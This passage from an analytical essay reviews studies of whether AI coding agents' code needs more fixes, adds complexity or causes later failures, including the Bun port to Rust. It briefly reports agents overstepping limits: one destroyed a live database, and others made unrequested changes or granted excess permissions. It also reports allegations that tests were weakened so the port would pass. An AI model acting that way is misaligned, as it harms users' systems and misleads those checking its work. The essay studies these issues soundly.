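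Agent pull requests that took more commits to finish were more likely to need a fix later, and the number of commits is already known at the time of the merge. Within the same repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, after adjusting for the number of files.

The agent that wrote the original code opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent work, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own work. These figures show who submitted the fix, but somebody may have had to notice the fault and ask the agent to fix it.

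The search looked for fixes only among the pull requests in AIDev, which seems to contain just a small part of the human work. This limitation could exaggerate both the gap and the share of self-repairs. AIDev has about eight human pull requests per repository over six months. By contrast, for *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) downloaded the closed pull requests of 489 popular Python repositories over up to a year. There were 220,612, or about 450 per repository.

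Suppose that 5 in every 100 merged pull requests need a fix, whoever wrote them. Agents make 4 of the 5 fixes to agent work, and people make 4 of the 5 fixes to human work. If the dataset contains every agent pull request but only half of the human ones, a search will find 4.5 fixes per 100 agent pull requests and 3 per 100 human ones. Agent work then appears to need 1.5 times as many fixes as human work, when the true rates are equal. Agents also appear to make 89% of the fixes to their own work instead of 80%. It is unclear how large this bias is in the real data.

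The comparison also covers few agents. The human data end on June 28, 2025, so only pull requests merged by late May could be observed for a full 30 days. Only four of these came from Cursor, and none from Copilot had a verified fix. Nearly all of the 74 repaired agent pull requests must therefore have come from Devin or the early weeks of Codex, which OpenAI released in mid-May.

### Counting bug-inducing changes

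Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used SZZ to compare 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same Python repositories and periods, with data up to November 20, 2025. They divided each repository's history with agents into four equal parts. In every part, agent pull requests contained a bug-inducing commit less often than human ones did, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was still very small.

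The measurement is too noisy to rule out a real difference. In an earlier test that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, the version of SZZ they used found 67% of the commits that introduced bugs, and only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced any.

Suppose that 10 of 100 agent pull requests and 15 of 100 human ones introduced a bug. If SZZ catches 67% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the clean ones, it flags about 20 agent and 23 human pull requests. As in the test, 39% of the flags are correct. The true human rate is 50% higher than the agent rate, but it looks only 13% higher. The difference would shrink in the same way if agents had the higher rate. If SZZ also makes more errors on one group's pull requests, the group with the lower true rate could appear to have the higher one.

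The share of agent pull requests with a bug-inducing commit fell between the second and third parts. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers had learned to review agents' work better or that the agents had improved. But people had less time to find bugs in the later code, which alone could cause a fall. This affects the comparison between agents and people within the same part less, because there was a similar amount of time to find bugs in both groups' code.

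### Warnings that remain in the latest version

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* tracks static-analysis warnings instead of lines or fixes. Liu and colleagues analysed 302,579 commits that carry a signature from one of five AI assistants. They compared the code just before and after each commit to find new warnings, then checked whether each warning was still in the latest version of the project. Of 464,900 warnings, 105,364 (22.7%) remained.

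| Age of the warning | Warnings | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The 22.7% is a snapshot, not a point on a survival curve. A survival curve needs the date each warning disappeared, but the latest version shows only whether the warning is gone, so one that disappeared after a day looks the same as one that disappeared after eight months. More than half of the warnings were less than three months old, and some of those still present will disappear later.

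The share of warnings still present goes up and down with age because the age groups contain different code. If they contained similar code, the share could only fall with age, since a removed warning is never counted as present again. Suppose busy projects remove every warning within a month and quiet projects never remove any. If 80% of the recent warnings are in busy projects, 20% remain. If only 70% of the older warnings are in busy projects, 30% remain, so the older group looks worse even though no project has changed how it handles warnings.

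A few large commits could have the same effect, since commits that added any warnings added more than 17 on average. The tracking also has some error. Two of the researchers checked 99 warnings by hand and found that the automatic label for whether a warning had survived was right about 85% of the time.

The study has no human comparison group, so it cannot show that AI code is worse than human code. The 22.7% of warnings that remained in AI code would be a good result if 35% remained in human code after a similar time, but a bad one if only 10% did. A warning may also have disappeared because the whole file was deleted, rather than because someone fixed the problem.

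Liu and colleagues compared the warnings that AI commits added with those they removed. The commits added almost as many code-smell warnings as they removed (432,748 and 439,817), but about 1.5 times as many security warnings. People's commits may well have a similar balance, since projects usually gain code over time.

### A newer group of projects

Most data comparing agents with people come from pull requests opened before August 2025. Xia and Miller (2026) provide a newer comparison in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* They tracked the lines that people and agents added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Like Rahman and colleagues, they compared agent and human lines within the same repository.

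By the end, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unchanged, but the agent lines were newer on average. The Cox model, which accounts for this, gave a hazard ratio of 1.11 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the difference was not significant.

Bug-fixing commits, by contrast, changed agent-written lines at 1.51 times the rate for human-written lines (95% interval 1.06 to 2.16). After 180 days, they had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. Projects varied widely, and agent code tended to need more changes relative to human code in projects that merged more pull requests without review. This association may not be causal, because projects that skip reviews probably differ in other ways too.

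The result for repairs depends on sorting commits correctly. Xia and Miller sorted them with rules based on messages and file types, and used a language model for unclear cases. The resulting labels closely matched those one author assigned to 100 commits. But when Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their older data, the result changed with the classifier. In the newer study, agents made nearly half of the changes to lines written by agents. If agents are more likely than people to call a change a "fix", agent code would appear to need more repairs even if the changes were the same. This is conjecture, and nobody has tested it on the newer data.

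### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies count different events:

| Study | Event | Agent code compared with human code | Observed until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to a line | Later if pull requests count equally (0.83), no significant difference if lines do (0.91) | December 2025 |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fix within 30 days | More often (odds ratio 1.62) | June 2025 |
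| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Change that SZZ labels as bug-inducing | Slightly less often, mostly not significant | November 2025 |
| Xia and Miller | Any change to a line | No significant difference (1.11) | May 2026 |
| Xia and Miller | Change to a line by a bug fix | More often (1.51) | May 2026 |

A modification is any change to code, a correction is a change that repairs something, and a defect is a fault, which may never lead to a change. Corrections are a small part of all modifications, so agent code can need many more corrections than human code while its lines last almost as long. Suppose that developers change 30% of human lines within six months, including 2.7% in bug fixes. If they change 4.0% of agent lines in bug fixes and the same share as human lines for other reasons, the total rises only to 31.3%. A study of how long lines survive could easily miss that increase, even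 though bug fixes are almost 50% more common.

The two papers also differ in their time windows and agents. The advantage for agent lines in *Will It Survive?* appeared only after the first two weeks, while half of the fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?* came within one week. Copilot and Codex account for the longer survival of agent lines, but Copilot contributed no verified fixes to the comparison with people.

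The studies also disagree about who maintains agents' code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the same agent that wrote the code submitted most of the fixes. In the follow-up by Rahman and colleagues, people made most of the modifications to agent code by every count the researchers used. Xia and Miller found that people made slightly more than half of the bug fixes to agent lines. The missing human pull requests in AIDev could explain much of this disagreement.

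Agent code from 2025 and early 2026 probably did not need changing sooner than human code overall, but it probably needed somewhat more bug fixes. Two studies with different data and methods support the finding about bug fixes, though each has a weakness that could exaggerate the difference. The SZZ results are weak evidence against it. None of these projects was observed after May 2026, and Xia and Miller combine all agents into one group, so the findings may not apply to the models that developers use now.

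### Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written commits

Some security faults can be traced to a particular AI-written commit. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot added code that inserted a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query, which could have let an attacker run their own commands on the database. The code stayed in the project for several weeks, until a maintainer rewrote it. Liu and colleagues found this case with static analysis and don't report that anyone exploited it.

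To measure rates, researchers have mostly relied on scanners. Xia and Miller found that agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line of source code as human commits, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. They also checked the third-party packages that each commit brought in against a database of publicly known vulnerabilities. Agents introduced 1.10 times as many of these vulnerabilities as humans per changed line in the files that list packages. Because the vulnerabilities are in other people's code, they reflect the agent's choice of package version rather than the code it wrote.

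*Not All Agents Are Equal* found the opposite in older data, from December 2024 to July 2025. The odds that agent code contained a suspicious security pattern were 0.63 times those for human code, mainly because agent code had fewer hardcoded passwords and keys and fewer commands that run text as code. Projects also reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the human rate. The two studies used different scanning rules and mixes of agents, so they do not show that agents became less secure.

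Later security fixes are closer to evidence of real harm, but they are rare. Xia and Miller estimate that these fixes changed agent-written lines at 1.20 times the rate for human-written lines. The interval is 0.82 to 1.75, so the true rate for agent-written lines could be lower than the human rate or considerably higher.

None of these studies starts from disclosed vulnerabilities in a project's own code. Researchers could build a register of these vulnerabilities by finding the fix for each one, using SZZ to trace it back to the commit that introduced the vulnerability, and checking whether that commit carries an AI signature. Each entry would be a confirmed fault rather than a scanner's warning.

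Such a register would miss many cases. If SZZ finds 58% of the responsible commits, as the basic version did on Linux, and half of all AI-written commits carry a signature, the register would identify 29% of the vulnerabilities that AI introduced. To turn its count into a rate, researchers would also need to know how much AI-written code was in use and for how long.

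## Projects and companies before and after adopting AI tools

Tracing a fault back to a commit works only if a single commit caused the harm. To measure harm that builds up from many individually harmless changes, researchers compare whole projects or companies before and after they adopt AI tools. Slow review is one example. Suppose a team's agents and developers submit 12 changes a day and its reviewers can read 10. After 20 working days, 40 changes are waiting, and even a developer who never uses AI waits four days for a review. Duplicated code is another problem that builds up gradually, even though each copy works.

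### Difference-in-differences

A simple before-and-after comparison attributes everything that changed to the tool. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change that occurred over the same period in a group that did not adopt it. Take the average number of static-analysis warnings per project:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 200 | 300 | +100 |
| Comparison projects | 150 | 180 | +30 |

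The estimated effect is 100 − 30 = 70 warnings. Researchers often use logarithms instead, which compare percentage changes. Warnings in the comparison projects grew by 20%, so at the same rate the adopters would have reached 240 warnings. They reached 300, which is 25% more.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool, even if they started at different levels. Suppose the adopters took up the tool because they were about to build a large feature, which would have brought them to 270 warnings even without it. The tool's true effect would then be 11%, not 25%. Researchers usually check whether the groups changed in the same way before adoption, but this check would not reveal the effect of the new feature, because work on it began when the adopters started using the tool.

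### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Projects can store instructions for Cursor in a configuration file, and the researchers used the date such a file was first committed as the adoption date. They found 806 public repositories with at least 10 stars that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The median repository had three contributors.

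The comparison group had 1,380 repositories that never adopted Cursor during the study. The researchers estimated each repository's probability of adopting from its earlier activity, then matched every adopter with three others that had a similar probability and the same main language. The match was imperfect, since adopters had about four times as much recorded activity on average.

The projects adopted Cursor at different times, so the standard regression can compare later adopters with earlier ones that Cursor has already affected. To avoid this, He and colleagues fitted a model only to months without Cursor, used it to predict what each adopter would have done without the tool, and subtracted the prediction from the actual result.

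| Outcome | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Cognitive complexity of the codebase | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |

The gain in speed was temporary. Commits rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month. After two months, neither measure showed a significant gain. Warnings and complexity stayed high for the six months that the researchers plotted.

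### Did the added complexity slow later work?

A second analysis predicts how many lines a project adds next month from its complexity this month, holding constant its size, recent output and use of Cursor. Complexity and output can affect each other, so the model uses complexity from two and three months earlier to isolate the part of complexity that current output could not have caused.

The coefficients in the results table imply that a project adds about 39% fewer lines the month after its complexity doubles, and about 33% fewer the month after its warnings double. (The paper's text gives 64.5% and 50.3%, which don't follow from the table.) A 41.6% rise in complexity would mean about 22% fewer lines. But after allowing for how the project was growing, this analysis attributes only a 9% rise to Cursor itself, which would mean about 6% fewer lines.

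Neither figure is large enough to explain why the speed gain disappeared. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the boost that the model attributes to Cursor. He et al. think it highly plausible that many developers became frustrated and used Cursor less. Output did remain higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, though they may edit those files more in busy months.

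Lines added are also an imperfect measure of later work. A team that spends a month simplifying its code may add few lines and still make the next change much easier.

### How reliable is the rise in complexity?

The estimated rise in complexity depends on the statistical method. The appendix reports results from another estimator, which compares each group of adopters with projects that had not yet adopted and adjusts only for the projects' characteristics before adoption. Its estimates are 3.8% less complexity and 10.5% fewer warnings, but neither is statistically significant.

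He and colleagues suggest that this estimator may be too noisy to detect a real increase, because many of the groups are small. Noise can't be the full explanation, because the estimator's 95% interval for complexity, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about −23% to +20% and excludes the main estimate of +41.6%. The methods agree much better on lines added. In *AI Is still making code worse*, Bowley concludes from the study that the tools themselves are contributing to the problem, but the evidence for a temporary gain in speed is stronger than the evidence for lasting damage.

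The adoption data are also rough. A configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much or for how long the team used it. The effects on warnings and complexity were larger in repositories where the people who edited these files made at least 80% of the commits, which suggests that Cursor contributed to them.

Comparison projects may have used AI too. Suppose AI raises complexity by 40% and half of the comparison projects adopt another assistant with the same effect. Their average complexity would rise by 20%, so the measured effect of Cursor would be only 17% (1.4/1.2). The study therefore measures what Cursor added to the tools developers were already using. A new study would have even more trouble finding projects without AI. *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that agents started over 40% of pull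 requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has better data on who used AI. It covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited use of commercial AI tools, and logs recorded who used them each month.

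The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with colleagues' output in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by about 1.5. The size of this effect is uncertain, since estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method.

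The average effect was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. Old, complicated code may reduce the benefit of AI, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could also explain the difference.

Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

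Pull requests that still received a written human review took longer to merge after volume increased. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Spotify has had a similar increase in volume. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company responded by adjusting its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back changes.

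### Do reverts capture delayed costs?

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. As output doubled at the company, reverts became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. At the April 2026 level of AI use, the estimated number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times what it would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers who opened an AI-written pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. The developers did so 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests, but they also opened pull requests for new features 4.8 points more often. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than spending a larger share of their time on repairs.

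The researchers interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. Reverts are a particularly poor measure of problems that appear later. Undoing a whole change is easiest in the first few days, before other code depends on it. After that, maintainers usually fix the faulty code in place. They fixed the faults in librealsense and firecrawl with small edits, so a count of reverts would have missed both. People also rarely revert a change because it duplicated a function or made the design confusing.

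Growth in output can also make the revert rate look too low. This month's reverts undo changes from earlier months, but the rate divides them by this month's pull requests. If output grows by 10% a month and developers revert a fixed share of changes six months after merging them, the rate will be 44% lower than it would be with steady output. The error is negligible when developers revert changes within a few days, so the measure works best for failures that are found quickly.

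The number of bug fixes may be more informative. By the same estimate, AI use multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. Developers may have been repairing new AI-written code, or fixing old bugs they never had time for. AI tools also write clearer titles, so more fixes may have been identified as fixes. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell how much each explanation contributed.

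### Code written and software released

If AI-written code creates extra work later, a large increase in code could produce a much smaller increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured both increases for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. This makes it less likely that the comparison developers were also using AI undetected, but other differences between the two years could affect the result.

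The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work on their own:

| Outcome | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort needed to review and release it. If code and human effort have equal weight, the output of one stage is

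output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

This result fits the review queue at the company that doubled its output, but it does not show that AI-written code needs more upkeep. Developers who spend more time reviewing good code would produce the same pattern. Each release may also contain more new features than before. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not.

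### GitClear's figures and the meaning of churn

GitClear, which sells code analytics, publishes widely quoted figures on AI and maintainability. Its June 2026 analysis covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplicated blocks of at least five lines rose by 81%. Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign that developers are reorganising code for reuse, fell by 70%. Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year fell by 74%, and code that hides errors rose by 47%.

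These are trends over time without a comparison group, so they include the effects of everything else that changed. AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of all commits. If all commits were the same size and the other three-quarters had not changed, AI-assisted commits would need 4.2 times the old rate of duplication to raise the overall rate by 81%. GitClear may have missed some AI use, or the mix of projects it analyses may have changed.

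The fall in changes to old code may be partly due to growth in new code. If GitClear measures changes to old code as a share of all changes, the share falls whenever developers write more new code, even if they maintain the old code as much as before. This would explain the entire 74% fall only if the total number of changes grew to 3.8 times its old level.

GitClear's research became well known for measuring churn, beginning with Harding (2024), by the company's chief executive. ITPro's *AI coding assistants might speed up software development* defines churn as the percentage of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after completing them. Churn rose from 3–4% before AI assistants to 5.5% in 2023, and GitClear expected about 7% in 2024. In 2026, Harding told LeadDev that churn had increased "only somewhat".

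Churn counts both repairs and ordinary iteration. If a developer commits a rough version of a web page on Monday and improves its layout on Wednesday, the changed lines count as churn, just as they would if the change had fixed a crash. A team that commits small drafts will therefore have more churn than one that commits only finished work, even if the resulting code is identical. The two-week window also misses slow failures, such as the faults in librealsense and firecrawl, which took maintainers more than two weeks to repair.

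Total churn is also misleading unless it is compared with the amount of code produced. GitClear's *AI Research Background* reports that heavy AI users produced 9 times as much churn as non-users, but also 4 to 10 times as much durable code. Their churn per unit of durable code was therefore 0.9 to 2.25 times that of non-users. GitClear cautions that the difference in output partly reflects which developers use AI most.

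GitClear has a commercial interest in this research. *Best Free Developer-Friendly Analytics* promotes the company's service by offering new customers the same statistics for their own code, and *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* makes readers a similar offer. The company benefits when managers worry about these figures, though this does not make the figures wrong.

### DORA's results on delivery stability

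DORA, a research programme at Google, asks people who build software how reliably their organisations deliver it. One of its measures is the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a failure and need immediate repair. This rate reflects real harm more directly than churn or complexity does.

In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% decrease in throughput and a 7.2% decrease in stability, ITWeb reports. Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a June and July 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). In that survey, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Nathen Harvey of DORA told TechTarget it was no surprise that speed improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

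Google Cloud (2025) attributes the lower stability to the larger volume of changes, which causes trouble for teams without strong automated tests and fast feedback. More changes would normally cause more failures, but not a higher failure rate per deployment. The rate would rise only if the changes also became riskier or the checks weaker. A decline in human review, like the one at the company that doubled its output, could weaken the checks.

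The survey can't show that AI caused the instability. It compares respondents at one point in time instead of following organisations before and after adoption, and a struggling organisation may be especially keen to try AI.

### Where the studies agree and differ

| Study | Outcome | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (Cursor) | Complexity of the codebase | Similar projects | +41.6%, or no significant change with another method |
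| He and colleagues (802 developers) | Reverts as a share of pull requests | The same developers earlier | No rise |
| Demirer and colleagues | Releases | Similar developers a year earlier | +30%, against +180% for commits |
| GitClear | Duplicated blocks | Earlier years | +81% |
| Google (DORA) | Reported delivery stability | Respondents with less AI use | Lower |

The studies all found that AI raises the amount of code developers produce, at least at first. The evidence from the company, GitHub and DORA also suggests that testing, review and release have trouble keeping up. The studies' results differ more on whether the code itself gets worse, in large part because they measure different things.

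For example, GitClear and the Cursor study measure duplication differently, so their results could both be correct. GitClear looks for repeated blocks in code changes, while the Cursor study measures the duplicated share of the whole codebase and generally counts only longer blocks. If new code makes up a tenth of a codebase and contains 81% more duplication than the old code, the duplicated share of the whole codebase rises by only about 8%, close to the Cursor study's estimate of 7%.

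The revert rate can also stay flat while stability falls. If a deployment fails and a developer repairs it with a quick edit, DORA's failure rate rises but the number of reverts does not. The number of bug fixes can rise too, as it did at the company. The studies that followed merged code also found more fixes to agents' work, even though most of its lines lasted about as long as human ones.

The studies disagree about speed for a different reason. The gain from Cursor disappeared after two months, while the gain at the company kept growing for at least nine months. The company study counted a developer as an AI user only in months with logged use, whereas the Cursor study counted a project as an adopter even if everyone had stopped using the tool. The company's developers also had newer models and an explicit target. In DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI, productivity falls for one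 to three months before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). This could happen if teams write more code immediately but need time to learn how to check it.

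## Incidents, deferred side effects and surveys from running systems

A company's change failure rate does not show why its deployments failed. Some causes lie outside the code, in the data, accounts and servers a program uses. An agent's work can therefore pass every test and still cause a failure weeks later, when traffic rises or a password expires.

### Why some faults need a running system

Some faults appear only when many requests arrive at once. *The Bug That Shipped*, a blog post by Vagabond Research, describes code that five models wrote to handle ten common production problems. One program resends a failed request to an outside service, such as a payment provider, after waiting one second and then two. Suppose 1,000 clients lose contact at the same moment with a provider that can handle 600 requests a second. They all retry at once, overload the provider and fail again. If each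 client waited a random time between one and three seconds, only about 500 requests would arrive each second. A test with one client passes either way, so the fault stays hidden until the provider has an outage at a busy time.

A careful reader could find this fault in the code. The models caught such problems 13% of the time when they reviewed their own work in the usual way, and every time when they were asked what could break in production.

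Corrupted data can build up because each wrong record looks plausible. Suppose an agent changes how a shop calculates discounts, and 10 of each day's 500 orders get the wrong total. An accountant notices 60 days later, when 600 records are wrong. Fixing the code leaves those records wrong, and if the shop keeps backups for only 30 days, every backup contains errors too.

An expired credential causes a failure on a date that someone could have looked up. If an agent connects two services with an access token that lasts 90 days, every check passes until the token expires. Common models of delay predict this kind of failure badly. Suppose a model assumes that a quarter of changes eventually fail, after an exponential delay averaging 60 days. On day 89, the estimated chance that this change will ever fail would be 7%, although it is certain to fail the next day.

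A fault in a scheduled job stays hidden until the job next runs. If an agent breaks a monthly billing script at a random point in the month, the first faulty run comes about 15 days later on average. A fault in a year-end calculation can stay hidden for much longer.

An abandoned cloud resource may cost money without ever causing a failure. A forgotten test server at $2 an hour costs $1,440 over 30 days, and its owner may not find out until the bill arrives.

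An agent can cause harm in two ways when it changes permissions. If it removes a right that only the quarterly report needs, the report fails at the end of the quarter. If it grants too much access to make an upload work, everything keeps running, and harm occurs only if somebody misuses the access. A follow-up study that measures only actual harm may therefore count a dangerous change as safe.

Developers usually try changes in a staging environment, a trial copy of the live system, but its settings often differ from the real ones. Help Net Security's *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (2026) describes a survey by LocalStack, which sells isolated cloud environments for testing. In the survey, 97% of respondents reported production failures that staging could not reliably catch, including problems with resource limits, secrets and access policies. Of the respondents, 79%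 said they give agents cloud access for development, testing or staging.

### How to detect deferred side effects

A comparison of the whole system before and after an episode can reveal leftover servers, new permissions and changed files on the day of delivery. A running system also changes by itself, for instance by writing logs. To allow for this, a researcher can run an identical copy for the same length of time without the agent:

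unexplained changes = (changes with the agent) − (changes that also occur without it) − (changes the task required)

Suppose 40 items change on the system where the agent runs. Of these, 25 also change in the untouched copy, and the task required another 12. A person can then inspect the remaining three, which might be a running server, a wider access rule and a token that will expire. The comparison has to cover the project, the cloud account and the user's other files, because agents also do damage outside the project folder. It can identify conditions that could lead to harm, but it can't show whether the harm will occur.

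A researcher can test for faults that depend on a date by running the system on a simulated clock. Moving the clock forward 90 days makes a 90-day token expire during the test. The clock should advance in steps so that every scheduled job runs when it is due. If it jumps 90 days at once, a daily job that writes 10 wrong records may run only once and leave 10 errors instead of 900. Outside services still run on real time, so the researcher also needs a simulated version of the service that issues the token.

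Replaying later traffic tests a change against requests that nobody thought of when writing the tests. The researcher records real requests from the weeks after delivery, sends them to copies of the old and new versions, and compares the responses. Some responses differ for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp, so the researcher also compares two copies of the old version. If those two copies disagree on 100 of 10,000 requests, and the old and new versions disagree on 130, roughly 30 disagreements come from the change, and some of those may be intended. Replaying the requests at their original speed also tests the system under load.

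Replay is limited in practice because the copies must not send real emails or charge real cards, and because later requests can depend on earlier responses. For example, a request to cancel order 512 works correctly only if the test copy gave that order the same number.

Other processes can also undo an agent's work. Suppose an agent repairs a website by editing a settings file directly on the server. The site works and the agent passes, but the next deployment replaces the file with the old version from the repository. A researcher can catch this by running the deployment and other routine jobs, then scoring the episode again.

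Benchmarks that only run tests on the finished code, such as SWE-bench, use none of these methods. The safety scan in OSWorld 2.0, which searched an agent's uploaded files for a planted access key, is a narrow form of state inspection. Curtail, a company that sells testing tools, looked for unrequested changes more broadly. According to ChannelNews' *Les agents de programmation basés sur l'IA endommagent du code*, Curtail ran more than 2,000 trials with 88 models. An agent that fixed a bug also made about four unrequested changes, while the functional tests still passed. Many of these changes may be harmless, and Curtail benefits if customers worry about them.

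### The port of Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is a first-hand account of a large agent project and the faults that surfaced afterwards. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Sumner, now works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, Sumner had Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent memory errors. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and two separate copies reviewed each piece of code. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in model use.

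Sumner merged the port on May 14, after the full test suite passed on every platform. On Debian Linux alone, the suite had 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million checks. By July 8, Sumner nevertheless knew of 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed.

Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` out of release builds, the versions meant for users. One of these expressions added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer edits it. Release builds skipped this step, which broke refreshing for some projects. Debug builds still ran it, so a test on a debug build could not have found the fault.

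Another regression appeared only in large projects. The port contained a placeholder value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Bun crashed when real projects reached the new limit. Other regressions were a crash on certain text with an odd number of bytes and a stray "r" after package names in a menu.

Sumner does not date the individual reports, so the account shows only that each repair came within 55 days of the merge. It also gives no cost for the repairs. Claude Code began using the port on June 17, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on a Mac and found the names of 563 Rust files, which supports the claim that the port was in use.

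Some users were less satisfied. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported soon after the merge that people were filing bugs that the Zig version did not have. Critics also said that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner reports that the team skipped or deleted no tests, but a team can weaken a test without doing either. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complained mostly about the release schedule. Users had waited three months for a stable version, the longest gap since 2022.

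People also disagree about how much the AI was to blame. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, criticizes Bun's engineering from before the port. Kelley created Zig and is hardly neutral about a project that left it, but two of the regressions support this criticism. The original code put necessary work inside an assertion, which was safe in Zig but not in the translation. The filename crash involved an old counting error that had been practically impossible to trigger until the port lowered the limit. In both cases, a change the agents made turned a weakness in human code into a failure.

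Sumner also counts 128 bugs from the last Zig version that no longer occur in the port. This count isn't directly comparable with the 19 regressions, because users had had much longer to find faults in the old code.

Later totals are even harder to interpret. When Bun (2026) released the stable version on August 20, it reported more than 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3.0, which came out long before the port. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 on October 10. Neither total is a count of port regressions. Agents also kept changing the code, and Piirainen counted about 15,800 commits in one month from the project's automated account. A fault that a user found in October could therefore have come from the old Zig code, the port or one of those later commits.

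### A destroyed database and outages at Amazon

Some damage happens during the episode but in parts of the system that nobody would score. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a new website when he realised that the live site was being destroyed, including a database with years of course data. He noticed quickly because he was watching. If nobody had been, a score based only on the new website could have missed the loss, while a comparison of the whole system would have caught it. Responsibility is shared in a case like this, since an agent can only destroy a live system it has access to.

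The role of AI in a series of outages at Amazon's online shop is much less certain. According to Futurism's *A Grim Truth Is Emerging in Employers' AI Experiments*, which cites the Financial Times, managers called engineers together and named "gen-AI assisted changes" as a possible contributing factor. Senior engineers now have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Outsiders can't work out the delay or the cost without a particular change to trace. Even if AI-assisted changes contributed, the outages might have happened without them.

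### The New Relic and Undo surveys

Surveys cover more organisations than case reports, but they rely on what people remember and believe. Hanover Research surveyed 200 people in the United States online for New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026). All were managers or above at organisations that use AI to write software, and all had a say in buying software. New Relic sells tools that monitor running systems, and the report recommends such tools.

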